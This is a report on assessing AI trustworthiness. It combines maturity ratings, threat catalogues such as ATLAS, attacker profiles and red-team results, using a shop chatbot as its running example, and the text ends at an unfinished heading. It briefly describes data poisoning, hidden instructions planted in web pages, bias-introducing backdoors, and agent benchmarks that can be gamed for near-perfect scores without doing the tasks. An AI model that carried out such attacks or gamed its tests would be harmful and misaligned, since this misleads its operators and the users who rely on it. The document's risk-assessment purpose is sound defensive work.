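# Assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems with threat and adversary information

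## What does it mean to assess whether an AI system is trustworthy?

The trustworthiness of an AI system is the degree to which it has the properties that justify relying on it, such as safety, security, accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. It cannot be measured directly, so an assessor judges it for a particular use, based on evidence about the system, the people who run it and the people who might attack it. This evidence can include how mature the responsible organisation's practices are, which threats the system faces, how capable its likely attackers are, and what happened when testers attacked it with permission. Published proposals for combining an organisation's maturity with evidence about its attackers date only from the mid-2020s, and few people have tested them.

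A common starting point for the properties themselves is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in January 2023. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics. They are easier to grasp with a system in mind, so take a small online shop whose customer-service chatbot answers questions, processes orders and gives troubleshooting instructions. Seralidou, Kioskli and colleagues (2025) use this example to demonstrate *AI_TAF*, their AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework. For such a chatbot the seven characteristics would mean roughly the following:

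- **Valid and reliable:** it gives correct answers about stock, prices and returns, and goes on doing so in everyday use.
- **Safe:** its troubleshooting instructions do not lead a customer to get hurt or damage property.
- **Secure and resilient:** it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully, for instance by handing the customer to a person.
- **Accountable and transparent:** customers can find out that they are dealing with a machine, and somebody answers for its mistakes.
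- **Explainable and interpretable:** staff can work out how it came to refuse a refund and what the refusal means.
- **Privacy-enhanced:** it does not reveal one customer's address or order history to another.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** it does not serve some groups of customers worse than others.

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy. NIST says trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so an average across the seven is a poor summary. A chatbot that gives out home addresses is not mostly trustworthy, even if it is accurate, polite and well defended. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so two competent assessors can set different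 thresholds for the same chatbot.

The list may also change, because NIST is revising version 1.0. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now opens with a note that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction could well affect the wording on fairness.

### Trustworthiness is not trust

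*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle et al., 2025) defines trust as a user's willingness to use a system's results in their decisions. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, judged against a task and a user's needs. Users may trust a chatbot too much because it writes fluently, or stop using a sound one after a single embarrassing answer. The paper aims to make users' trust match the system's trustworthiness. How much evidence that takes depends on the stakes, and the paper contrasts an analyst working on nuclear non-proliferation with a curious student.

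Not every paper separates being trustworthy from being seen as trustworthy. *Towards a Human-Centric AI Trustworthiness Risk Management Framework* (Kioskli, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) first defines trustworthiness through reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and accountability, but later calls an artefact trustworthy if people perceive it as capable, honest and kind. Under the later definition, a system would qualify just by making a good impression. Surveys of what users think of a system are useful for studying trust, but they cannot replace an assessment of the system.

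A system's performance is also distinct from how well that performance is known. The performance scale that Steinmetz and colleagues propose runs from unknown performance at the bottom to comprehensive measurement at the top, so a system that its developers have measured thoroughly and found mediocre can reach the top. Anyone reading a high rating has to check whether it describes how well the system performs or how thoroughly it was measured.

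### Threat, vulnerability, impact and risk

Seven broad characteristics give an assessor little to act on. Risk analysis, which the field borrows from computer security, breaks them into specific things that could go wrong.

A *threat* is a potential event, deliberate or accidental, that could damage the system's trustworthiness. Suppose the shop retrains its chatbot every month on past conversations. Someone could poison the training data by holding hundreds of fake conversations in which a shop assistant seems to have agreed to a one-year return period, until the chatbot starts offering it to everybody. Security engineers call this data poisoning. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat can exploit. Here, the weakness is that nobody checks the conversations before the chatbot is trained on them. The *impact* is the severity of the resulting harm, which in this case includes refunds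 the shop never owed and quarrels with misled customers.

*Risk* joins these three. NIST's general guide to security risk assessment, Special Publication 800-30, works with threats, vulnerabilities and impact, together with the likelihood that a threat will exploit a weakness. Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues (2025), in *trustSense*, a paper on a questionnaire tool for rating teams, condense the idea into a product:

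Risk = Threat × Impact × Vulnerability

Here "threat" means how likely the event is. The formula is less exact than it looks, because an assessor normally picks each factor from a short ordinal scale, whose levels are ordered but need not be equally spaced. On a scale of one to five, a very likely event with trivial consequences (5 × 1 × 4) scores 20, the same as a very unlikely event with grave consequences (1 × 5 × 4). Seralidou and colleagues say that the result is an index for ranking risks, that a score of 80 does not mean a likelihood of 80%, and that the risk owner should read the components along with the total.

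Keeping the components separate also shows which of them a safeguard changes. In the worked example, the shop already validates its data, which lowers its vulnerability to poisoning but not the threat, since an attacker may try just as often as before. The shop's managers then decide how to handle the remaining risk. They deal with anything rated "very high" immediately, put off "high" risks until the following year and accept the rest.

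The assessor can estimate likelihood, vulnerability and impact in the same way for events that don't involve an attacker. For example, if a manufacturer changes a product and nobody updates the manual that the chatbot draws on, customers will get wrong instructions.

### Four inputs, four kinds of evidence

*Maturity* bears on whether the people in charge would prevent, notice and respond to problems. A maturity score rates how well established their practices are, usually on a few ordered levels. It comes from an audit or a questionnaire that the team fills in, and can be produced without using the chatbot.

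*Threat information* is evidence about which attacks occur, who carries them out and how. It comes from observation: the shop's own logs, criminal investigations, and public catalogues such as ATLAS, a knowledge base of attack techniques against AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. For a new kind of system, there may be little to observe. Tsalapati, Giotis and colleagues found few documented incidents when they assessed an AI assistant that helps journalists check facts (*Towards a Trustworthy AI Solution for Disinformation Detection*, 2026). Where the literature offered no relevant evidence, they estimated likelihoods from each component's design and exposure.

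*Adversary capability* is the skill, resources, access and time that an attacker has. Defenders can rarely measure it, so experts rate it. In *trustSense*, investigators score an attacker's persistence, adaptability, technical expertise and resources, and the tool sorts the attacker into a category between "insufficient" and "sophisticated multi-sectoral expert". According to Kioskli and colleagues, the investigators base their scores on threat intelligence (threat information that someone has analysed for a decision) or on red-team exercises. The rating therefore partly summarises other inputs, and an assessor who treats it as independent confirmation of them counts the same evidence twice. Tsalapati and colleagues instead consider what an attack requires. Some attacks need only commonly available tools, while others need privileged access or prolonged probing.

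*Red-team results* show what happened when testers, with permission, attacked the system as an adversary would. The results are experimental evidence, because the testers choose their attacks, run them under stated conditions and count the successes, and others can in principle repeat the exercise. They are also the most direct evidence about the chatbot, since the testers attack the chatbot itself. The findings depend on which attacks the testers thought of and how much time they had.

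### Why one input is not enough

In the shop example, a single administrator with a high maturity rating operates the chatbot, and investigations of earlier incidents put the attackers' sophistication at very high. Her rating alone would reassure the owners, but the two ratings together suggest that she is competent and probably still outmatched. Under *AI_TAF*, that mismatch counts towards a higher risk level. However, Seralidou and colleagues make the attacker rating optional and suggest it for organisations with advanced threat-intelligence capabilities, which few small shops have.

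A good test result can mislead too. Suppose a red team spends a week attacking the chatbot and fails to extract any customer data. That result is useful, but it applies only to the attacks the team tried and the version it tested. If a new technique appears three months later and nobody at the shop reads the logs, the earlier result won't protect customers.

Software security has faced a version of this problem. In *On AI Security* (2026), the security technologist Schneier quotes the summary of a report by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. It describes how software security moved over thirty years from testing programs from the outside, to analyzing their code and design, to standards that rate the development process. The institute thinks a similar move will probably work for AI, though it doesn't expect the result to be a "security meter". It sharply criticizes benchmarks,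 the standard test sets on which developers compare models. *No Security Meter for AI* (Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, 2026), which announces the report, cites UC Berkeley research showing that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents can be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task.

This is a good argument against relying on test scores, but a weaker one for relying on process ratings, because a team can follow a sound process and still ship a vulnerable chatbot. Fortune (2026) reported in April that there was still no agreement on what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure, or on whether guidance should focus on capabilities or outcomes.

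Information about attackers is not enough on its own either. We can know that data poisoning is common without knowing whether this shop checks its data. Attackers may also have no motive for an attack they are capable of. For example, a state intelligence service could surely break the shop's chatbot, but it almost certainly has no reason to. Tsalapati and colleagues account for this by using the low criticality of their fact-checking assistant to cap every likelihood, because they consider targeted attacks on such a tool improbable.

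### Where adversary information stops helping

Evidence about attackers is most relevant to security, privacy and robustness (the ability to keep performing under changed or hostile conditions). It is partly relevant to safety. Steinmetz and colleagues describe safety as preventing harm from the system and security as preventing harm to it. Someone who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions causes both kinds of harm, but if the chatbot gives them by mistake, there is no attacker to study.

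Fairness and explainability are much more loosely connected to threats. NIST distinguishes systemic bias, computational and statistical bias, and human-cognitive bias, and notes that each can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent. If the shop's chatbot was trained mostly on text by fluent writers, it may do a bad job of serving customers whose grammar is poor, and this problem won't appear in any threat report. A model's opacity likewise doesn't depend on whether anyone attacks it.

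Technical and social threats to trustworthiness can overlap. *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* (Polemi, Praça and colleagues, 2024) separates technical threats, such as poisoning and hidden backdoors, from social ones, such as discrimination and lack of transparency, but it also describes backdoors that work by introducing bias into a model. An attacker can therefore make a system unfair on purpose. Systems can also be unfair without an attacker, and most of the evidence an assessor needs about fairness will come from measuring how the system treats different groups.

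How much this matters varies with the system. In 17 workshops, 75 media professionals judged the impact of a failure in each characteristic of the fact-checking assistant. They rated a loss of privacy as very high, and failures of fairness, and of accuracy and robustness, as high. Perfect knowledge of the attackers would help a good deal with privacy and somewhat with robustness, but it would leave much of the fairness question open. The shop's owners were in a similar position, because the two characteristics they cared about were robustness and fairness.

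### Where the proposal comes from

The explicit proposal to combine maturity and attacker ratings in one assessment of AI trustworthiness comes largely from Nineta Polemi, Kitty Kioskli and their co-authors. The two had argued since the early 2020s that profiling attackers gives a more realistic picture of how severe a vulnerability is. In May 2024, Polemi and colleagues applied this idea to AI. They argued that existing frameworks neglected both the psychology of attackers and the people defending the system, and that risk assessments should include profiles of both. *AI_TAF* added a scoring method in June 2025, and *trustSense* added the questionnaires in November.

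Much of this work belongs to FAITH, an EU-funded project that aims to measure and improve AI trustworthiness through seven large pilots, according to *Building trust in AI from development to deployment* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, also on CORDIS, reports that by the end of June 2025 FAITH had released a first version of the framework with more than 50 metrics and had started pilots in fields including healthcare, transport, education and wastewater management.

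The group involved is small. *trustSense* has five authors, all of whom work for trustilio, the Dutch company that developed the tool. The fact-checking study comes from outside trustilio, but its lead author works at the Athens Technology Center, which also employed one of the 2024 human-centric framework's co-authors.

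## What does an organisation's maturity score show?

The administrator who runs the shop's chatbot has a high maturity rating. How much the owners should rely on that rating depends on how the assessor arrived at it and whether highly rated teams have fewer problems. Almost all the evidence on the second point comes from ordinary computer security, because maturity models for AI are too new to have much of a track record.

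### From questionnaire to team score

trustSense, trustilio's questionnaire tool, has separate forms for three kinds of team. AI technical teams build and test the system, domain users such as clinicians or financial analysts act on its outputs, and cybersecurity defenders protect it. (Investigators fill in a fourth form, about attackers.)

The team forms share twelve dimensions, which Kioskli and colleagues call human traits. Four concern attitudes: integrity, motivation, a sense of responsibility and willingness to accept outside feedback. Seven concern whether the team anticipates threats, adapts after mistakes, recovers from incidents, solves problems, shares what it knows, follows policy and protects privacy. The last is whether it can get the technology and outside expertise it needs. A thirteenth block, technical proficiency, differs by role. It covers data governance, robustness and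 explainability for developers, questioning outputs and recognising bias for domain users, and detecting and recovering from incidents for defenders.

Teams of up to about eight people discuss the questions in a meeting, and the manager submits one agreed set of answers. In larger teams, each member opens the same anonymous link. The member's browser turns the answers into a score and sends it to a server, which adds it to a running total and then discards the individual score. The risk assessor sees the team's average, out of five, and advice for that level.

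Kioskli and colleagues weight every dimension equally to keep the method transparent and avoid subjective bias, but counting motivation as heavily as resilience is also a judgement. In *AI_TAF*, which contains an earlier version of the score, a risk manager rates the team's agreement with a set of statements, and the organisation picks the weights. The choice of weights can change the score considerably. Suppose a team scores 4 on twelve dimensions and 1 on resilience. With equal weights, its average is 49/13, or about 3.8. If the organisation gives resilience 30% of the weight, the average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. On the *AI_TAF* scale, where 3 means "substantial" and 4 means "high", the first result is close to "high" and the second to "substantial".

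Averaging across people also hides how much their scores differ. Ten members who each score 3 have the same average as five who score 5 and five who score 1, and the assessor can't tell these teams apart because the server keeps no individual scores. People admit weaknesses more readily when nobody can trace the answers to them, but this also means nobody can audit the answers afterwards. Small teams don't benefit much from the anonymity, because their manager hears what everyone says, and a junior employee may not want to say in a meeting that the manager's contingency plan is useless.

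### Practices that an auditor can check

Few teams will describe themselves as lacking integrity, and an assessor can't inspect their motivation. The *AI Maturity Assessment* (AIMA) instead rates what a team does. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) based it on its older Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which rates how organisations develop secure software.

According to Cyber Compliance Watch, AIMA covers eight domains, including privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each domain has three levels, from ad hoc practices to continuously improved ones, and two streams. "Create & Promote" covers putting a practice in place, and "Measure & Improve" covers monitoring and refining it. For example, an assessor would look for threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack the system) under design, and for monitoring and incident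 response under operations.

In the parent model, assessors score activities through multiple-choice questions, average the answers within each practice and add up the results. OWASP's guide to this process, *Step 2*, describes a lightweight assessment and a detailed one that requires evidence. It recommends the detailed version only to organisations that need "absolute certainty" about their scores. AIMA likewise allows both self-assessment and external audit. Two organisations can therefore hold the same AIMA score when one has shown an auditor its incident logs and the other has only answered the questions itself, so anyone relying on a score should ask how it was assessed.

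The SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) has 15 questions, takes about ten minutes and places an organisation in one of five stages. To limit optimism, respondents should cap a capability at the second stage if they can't point to a document, policy or metric that supports it. The rule is sensible, but respondents still have to apply it to themselves.

*The CASE Framework* (2026) criticises several maturity models for AI agents because they measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them, but not whether those activities suit the ways in which the system can fail. For example, the shop could hold a well-documented review of its chatbot's tone every quarter while nobody checks the conversations on which it retrains the chatbot. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges a related limit. Its AI Security Maturity Model rates a company's security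 programme, and the alliance has separate instruments for judging whether a particular AI project is secure.

### Rating the evidence about a system

In the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, "maturity" refers to how thoroughly people have studied a system for one particular task, rather than to a property of an organisation. Steinmetz and colleagues, most of whom work at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, have an expert who knows the system score it on five dimensions, each with four levels: not addressed, basic, systematic and comprehensive. The system must meet all of a level's criteria to reach it, so a strength on one criterion can't offset a gap on another, as it could if the score were an average.

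They demonstrate the model on two systems. One is the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, answering nuclear science questions for a non-proliferation analyst. The other is PhaseNet, a neural network that picks out seismic waves in sensor recordings. They rated it for detecting seismic events in Italy.

| Dimension | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2 | 1 |
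| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT did well on public science benchmarks but got only a 2 for performance, because those benchmarks did not test the analyst's task. PhaseNet got a 3 because researchers had measured its performance on the relevant Italian data and estimated the uncertainty. It got a 1 for safety and security because it had no guardrails against misuse and its developers had not considered security. That score does not mean that anyone had broken into it.

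This maturity model uses attack evidence only in its safety and security dimension, which requires red teaming from level 3 upwards. OpenAI red-teamed its models before release, but Steinmetz and colleagues note that it did not publish the explicit results, so users had to trust the company's own vetting.

The ratings will sometimes differ sharply from a team score. A very capable team that released a chatbot yesterday could score close to 5 on trustSense while the evidence about its chatbot is rated level 1. The strict scoring rule still requires judgement. Steinmetz and colleagues concede that some criteria are subjective because they wrote the model to fit many kinds of system.

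### What the trustSense trials established

The developers of trustSense first held workshops in which people from healthcare, media, shipping and cybersecurity reviewed the questions for clarity, relevance and completeness. They then revised the wording, structure and scoring in response. The workshops are decent evidence that practitioners understand the questions and find them relevant, but they can't show that teams with high scores run safer systems.

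The developers then wrote scripts that filled in the questionnaires as invented teams at different levels of experience. The beginners got low scores and basic advice, while the experts got high scores and suggestions that they mentor others. This is bound to happen if the arithmetic works, so the test could have caught a bug in the code but not a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing. The test is weak support for the phrase "empirically validated" in the paper's abstract.

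Only the pilot involved real teams. An unnamed mid-sized European healthcare provider used trustSense on two teams responsible for an AI-assisted diagnostic tool. The technical team averaged 3.9 out of 5 and the cybersecurity team 3.5. The technical team was weaker on resilience and openness to feedback, which Kioskli and colleagues interpret as a sign that it had rarely rehearsed its contingency plans. The cybersecurity team was weaker on motivation and commitment, which they attribute to fatigue from its workload. Managers then prioritised resilience workshops and mentoring between the teams. Three months later the teams assessed themselves again, and their scores on the weak dimensions had risen by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

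That could be a real improvement, but other things would produce the same numbers. Managers picked the lowest dimensions to work on, and unusually low scores tend to rise on a second measurement even if nobody does anything (regression to the mean). People who have just attended a resilience workshop also know what a good answer looks like. The change is also small. In a team of ten, the average rises by 0.4 if four people each move up one point. The scores could also understate improvement, because training can make people more aware of what they don't know, so they rate themselves lower even as they get better.

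The researchers could have subtracted the drift if they had included a control group of similar teams that answered both questionnaires without attending any workshops. Even then, they would have shown only that workshops raise self-ratings. To show that security improved, they would have needed to count incidents, or run a drill and time the response.

Kioskli and colleagues acknowledge much of this, listing response bias, incomplete validation across sectors and the short period the evidence covers as limitations. They also propose larger pilots in which sites could start at different times, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison. The authors work for trustilio and so have a stake in the tool, although they declare no conflicts of interest. Their stake doesn't make the results wrong, but one replication by people with no stake in the tool would be more useful than several more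 pilots by trustilio.

### How accurately organisations rate themselves

The Australian state of New South Wales (NSW) requires its agencies to rate their own cyber security maturity every year against the state's policy and the Essential Eight, a set of basic protections from the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The NSW Auditor-General's *Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy* examines whether those ratings were accurate.

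All nine agencies in the audit had overstated their maturity on at least one of 20 mandatory requirements, according to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*. Seven could not produce evidence for their Essential Eight ratings. FST Media reported that two agencies had claimed to have an approved cyber security plan, but the auditors found that neither had one.

An agency could fail this test by getting just one of the 20 requirements wrong, so the audit shows the direction of the bias more reliably than its size. Only five of the 104 agencies that rated themselves claimed level three or above on every requirement, so organisations apparently overrate themselves even when they admit to being fairly immature.

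How far this carries over to an AI team probably depends on what the team stands to gain. A team that answers anonymously, for its own improvement, has less reason to overrate itself than a supplier bidding for a contract. But a team assessed under *AI_TAF* does have something to gain, because a better team score can lower the system's official risk level.

Checking the agencies' reports would presumably help. A senior official told auditors in a later audit that agencies were more likely to comply if "someone might be looking over their shoulder", according to iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value*. The NSW Auditor-General's *Cyber security insights 2025* (2025) still lists a lack of independent assurance over these reports.

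### Whether better practices mean fewer incidents

Even an accurate maturity rating is useful only if it helps predict what will go wrong. Hardly anyone has checked whether ratings from AI maturity models do. *AgentStripes* (2026), which proposes a maturity model for AI agents, surveys the existing ones. The evidence for one five-level governance model comes entirely from simulation. Another model, for codebases where AI assists the developers, is based on one practitioner's experience over four months. Experts have reviewed a third, on controlling what agents can access, and compared it with known attacks, but no organisation has applied it yet.

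Computer security has a longer record, but it is hard to interpret because firms often buy protection after an attack, and attractive targets both buy more protection and suffer more attacks. In raw data, better-defended firms can therefore appear to have more incidents. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK* (2021), show how simple statistics on security and harm produce such spurious results. They argue for causal models that treat security as a hidden factor that researchers can observe only through indicators.

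Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 breaches. They expected security investments to prevent more breaches in hospitals that adopted practices substantively (the practices changed how people worked) than in hospitals that adopted them symbolically. Mendoza College of Business' summary, *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, reports that hospitals with more security systems did not have fewer breaches overall, that symbolic adopters did not use their systems effectively, and that substantive adopters had to wait for the benefits.

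This finding is a problem for maturity questionnaires, because a symbolic adopter can tick the same boxes as a substantive one. However, the researchers sorted hospitals in part by characteristics such as age and size, and did not watch staff at work. The label "symbolic" is therefore partly an interpretation of why certain kinds of hospital did worse.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, found a clearer benefit. They used an official survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021, which asked about 20 precautions and whether the firm had handled an attack in the past year. Firms with more precautions reported more incidents, as is usual in raw comparisons. To deal with this, the researchers took the 993 firms that knew about a 2017 government directive on cyber security and compared the 384 that said they had fully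 implemented it with the rest. They reasoned that firms which took the directive seriously had probably adopted precautions before the year the survey asked about, and not in response to that year's attacks.

With this correction, precautions reduced incidents. For the riskiest firms, which were large and relied on e-commerce and cloud services, adopting all six basic precautions cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. For large firms using cloud services, moving from 13 precautions to 18 cut the estimated chance from 81% to 58%.

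These are big effects, and they rest on modest differences. The firms that fully implemented the directive had 15.8 precautions on average, and 42% of them had handled an incident. The other firms had 14.7 precautions, and 49% had handled one. In its simplest form, the method divides the second gap by the first:

7 percentage points ÷ 1.1 precautions ≈ 6 points per precaution

The published estimates also adjust for size, industry and other characteristics. But if the firms that followed the directive were better managed in ways the survey didn't measure, the estimates overstate the effect of the precautions. They could also understate it, because the survey counted attempted attacks that a firm had to handle, and a watchful firm notices more attempts.

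A count of precautions also doesn't measure how well a firm implements them. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies, concludes that the quality of implementation matters more than whether a firm has a given precaution at all. For example, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, reduced the risk of compromise by 99% in a study of Microsoft accounts. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven precautions across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims. The reviewers suggest that organisations may have rolled it out inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. In either case, knowing only that a firm uses multi-factor authentication is not very informative.

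The number of incidents an organisation has also depends on its exposure. In one of the reviewed studies, the number of internet addresses and domains managed by web-hosting companies explained 71% of the variation in abuse on their networks, while dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A small, mediocre organisation may therefore have fewer incidents than a large, excellent one, and comparing their maturity scores without accounting for size would be misleading.

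Certification, where an outsider confirms that an organisation meets a standard, isn't conclusive either. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators by Toftegaard, which found mixed results on whether certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, improved the operators' technical security.

All of these outcomes concern security. They tell us nothing about whether a mature team builds a fairer or more accurate chatbot.

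### What an attack test can miss

The best argument for maturity scores is that they can cover how well an organisation detects a successful attack and recovers from it. A red team that extracts customer data from the shop's chatbot shows the owners that the attack works. But unless the exercise includes the defenders, it doesn't test whether anyone would notice the attack on a Sunday night, or how long the shop would take to restore an earlier version of the model. An assessor has to ask about detection and recovery or watch a drill.

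Some evidence suggests that monitoring, response planning and the ability to recover matter. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, the only studies of monitoring used questionnaires, because researchers usually can't see it by scanning a network from outside. In Marsh's data, two kinds of monitoring had the third and fourth strongest associations with fewer claims. IBM compared 26 factors that might affect the cost of a data breach, and a tested response plan was associated with the third-largest saving. Organisations able to recover from ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay, paid the ransom in 65% of incidents, compared with 84% for those that couldn't.

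Organisations may have a general level of maturity that individual precautions partly reflect. Those with multi-factor authentication paid ransoms less often than those without it (69% against 81%), even though a login check does nothing to restore locked data. The reviewers suspect that organisations which take one precaution also tend to have working recovery plans. This evidence is weak, since it consists of correlations, mostly from companies that sell insurance or security services. But it supports using maturity scores to judge detection and recovery more than to predict whether an attack will succeed.

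Maturity is also relevant to systems that don't exist yet. Whether anyone tests next month's version of the shop's chatbot depends on the administrator's habits, which a maturity assessment is meant to rate.

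## Where does threat information come from, and how reliable is it?

Before the shop's administrator tests next month's chatbot, she has to decide which attacks to test for and how likely each one is. She can learn which attacks are possible from several kinds of source, but hardly any show how often people attack chatbots like hers, so that number usually comes from an expert's judgement.

### What each source records and omits

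The shop's own logs are the most relevant source because they concern the system she is assessing. However, *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a single organisation sees only a small fraction of what attackers do, and that picking out the important signals takes expertise. Staff also leave incidents unreported. In their study of the fact-checking assistant, Tsalapati and colleagues expect this to happen more than once a year with its hate-speech detector, because staff think the problem has gone away or fear blame. Buying outside intelligence doesn't fix these gaps. The UK Home Office's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) advises departments to meet a minimum security standard before investing in it, because it supports monitoring but can't replace it.

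Catalogues of attack techniques help an assessor decide what to look for. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, sorts attacks into tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve) and techniques (how they do it). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. A more recent count by the training company EC-Council gives 170 techniques and 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and has expanded its coverage of AI agents. This growth shows that people are documenting more techniques, but it isn't evidence that attacks have become more common.

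ATLAS also labels each technique by the evidence behind it. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by attackers in a real incident. The labels help set priorities, but a single incident is enough for "realized", so that label doesn't distinguish a technique used once from one that criminals use every day.

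Analysts can also use the catalogues to make sense of incidents. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, or CTID (2026), investigated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and matched attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques to find the steps attackers depend on. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers attacks on ordinary computer systems. Its October 2026 version, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), adds techniques in which attackers use AI, and a campaign in which they used it to breach Mexican government infrastructure. The shop needs both catalogues because a thief could get at customer data through the chatbot or the server it runs on.

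Threat catalogues differ in age and scope. Tsalapati and colleagues used a 2021 catalogue from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was published before chatbots built on large language models were common. They had to fit newer attacks, such as instructions hidden in web pages, into its categories of "evasion" and "poisoning". They also note that OWASP introduced 17 threats relevant to language models and AI agents in 2025 alone. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) includes risks that involve no attacker, such as changes in the data a system receives and the loss of human skills. Its entries list damage, metrics and mitigations but not likelihood, which the assessor has to work out.

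Incident databases record harm that has already occurred, whether by attack or by accident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. Both draw mainly on news articles. The OECD uses language models to sort the news and groups related articles within four days of each other, so an incident that returns to the news a month later can be counted twice. At the AIID, volunteers submit articles and human editors check them. Just 123 named contributors made 84% of the submissions. The entries also contain little technical detail, which the systems' developers usually keep to themselves, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

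Some AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish reports on how people misuse their models. These companies can examine accounts and conversations that outsiders never see. But a report about criminals who use a model to write scam emails provides little information about criminals who attack a shop's chatbot. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also warns that the case counts in such reports depend on how much the company invests in detection, include harms that the company prevented, and may follow criteria that change over time.

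Government advisories warn about particular campaigns and about vulnerabilities in particular products. They help protect the shop's server but are unlikely to mention fake conversations in the shop's training data. The law also requires little reporting of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires certain providers and deployers to report serious incidents, but doesn't require the authorities to publish those reports. California's law covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious events, as will New York's from 2027. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents.

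### From a threat to a likelihood

The fact-checking assistant is a good example of how an assessor turns this patchy information into a number. Tsalapati and colleagues applied version 1 of *AI_TAF*, the FAITH project's method, to each of its components. For each threat they considered four things:

- **Attacker capability:** what skills, tools and access the attack requires.
- **Exposure:** whether the component is on the internet or takes in untrusted content.
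- **Criticality:** how critical the tool is under the EU AI Act.
- **Component type:** whether the component generates text, and so can fail in many ways, or follows fixed rules.

They then chose a frequency: "never", once every ten, five or two years, "once a year", or "more than once a year". Two components show how the criteria work. One compares a claim from an article with a local database of published fact-checks. The other searches the open web for articles that debunk the claim and uses a language model to sort the results.

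| Threat | Local database matcher | Open-web module |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (inputs crafted to cause errors) | Never | Once a year |
| Data disclosure | Never | Once a year |
| Denial of service through bad inputs | Once every 5 years | More than once a year |
| Failure or malfunction | Once every 5 years | More than once a year |
| Poisoning | Once a year | More than once a year |
| Human error | More than once a year | More than once a year |

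The two components have different ratings for evasion. An attacker can publish a web page with hidden instructions that the open-web module may read, but the local matcher only compares the claim with stored entries, so the assessors saw no route for such an attack. The ratings for data disclosure also differ, because the open-web module sends its queries to outside search services, while the database is already open to users. Human error gets the top rating for both, because someone can mislabel a fact-check in the database as easily as they can misconfigure a web search.

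The ranking of the two components is convincing. The frequencies are much less so, because few incidents were documented and the development team and a risk assessor had to estimate. They cited research where they found any, but research on an attack usually shows that it works, not how often people try it. For example, *PoisonedRAG*, one of the papers cited for the matcher's poisoning rating, demonstrates a way to corrupt the documents a language model consults. That is a good reason to take the threat seriously, but it doesn't support "once a year" over "once every five years".

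The scale also puts an attack that happens twice a year in the same top category as one that happens twice a day. The "never" category is riskier, because if an assessor codes it as zero and multiplies it by impact and vulnerability, the risk is zero however bad the consequences would be. "Never" is also a very strong claim. Someone spreading disinformation could perhaps word a false claim so that the matcher fails to connect it with the fact-check that debunks it. The study justifies the matcher's low ratings partly by saying that the matcher takes no untrusted input, which seems inconsistent with the study's estimate that someone will poison the matcher's database once a year.

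The assessment also treats each component in isolation, although a bad output from one could cause errors in the next. In *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, Senior and Taylor describe Spyderisk, a tool that traces such chains. The user draws a model of the system and sets starting values for how far each component can be trusted to behave correctly. The software works out which threats could cause others. For instance, if corrupted training data can make a training algorithm unreliable, the software raises the likelihood of an unreliable algorithm to reflect the likelihood of corrupted data. It repeats this process until the likelihoods stop rising. This catches chains a person might miss, but it can't make up for missing incident data, because people still have to supply the starting values.

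### Would anyone target a low-criticality tool?

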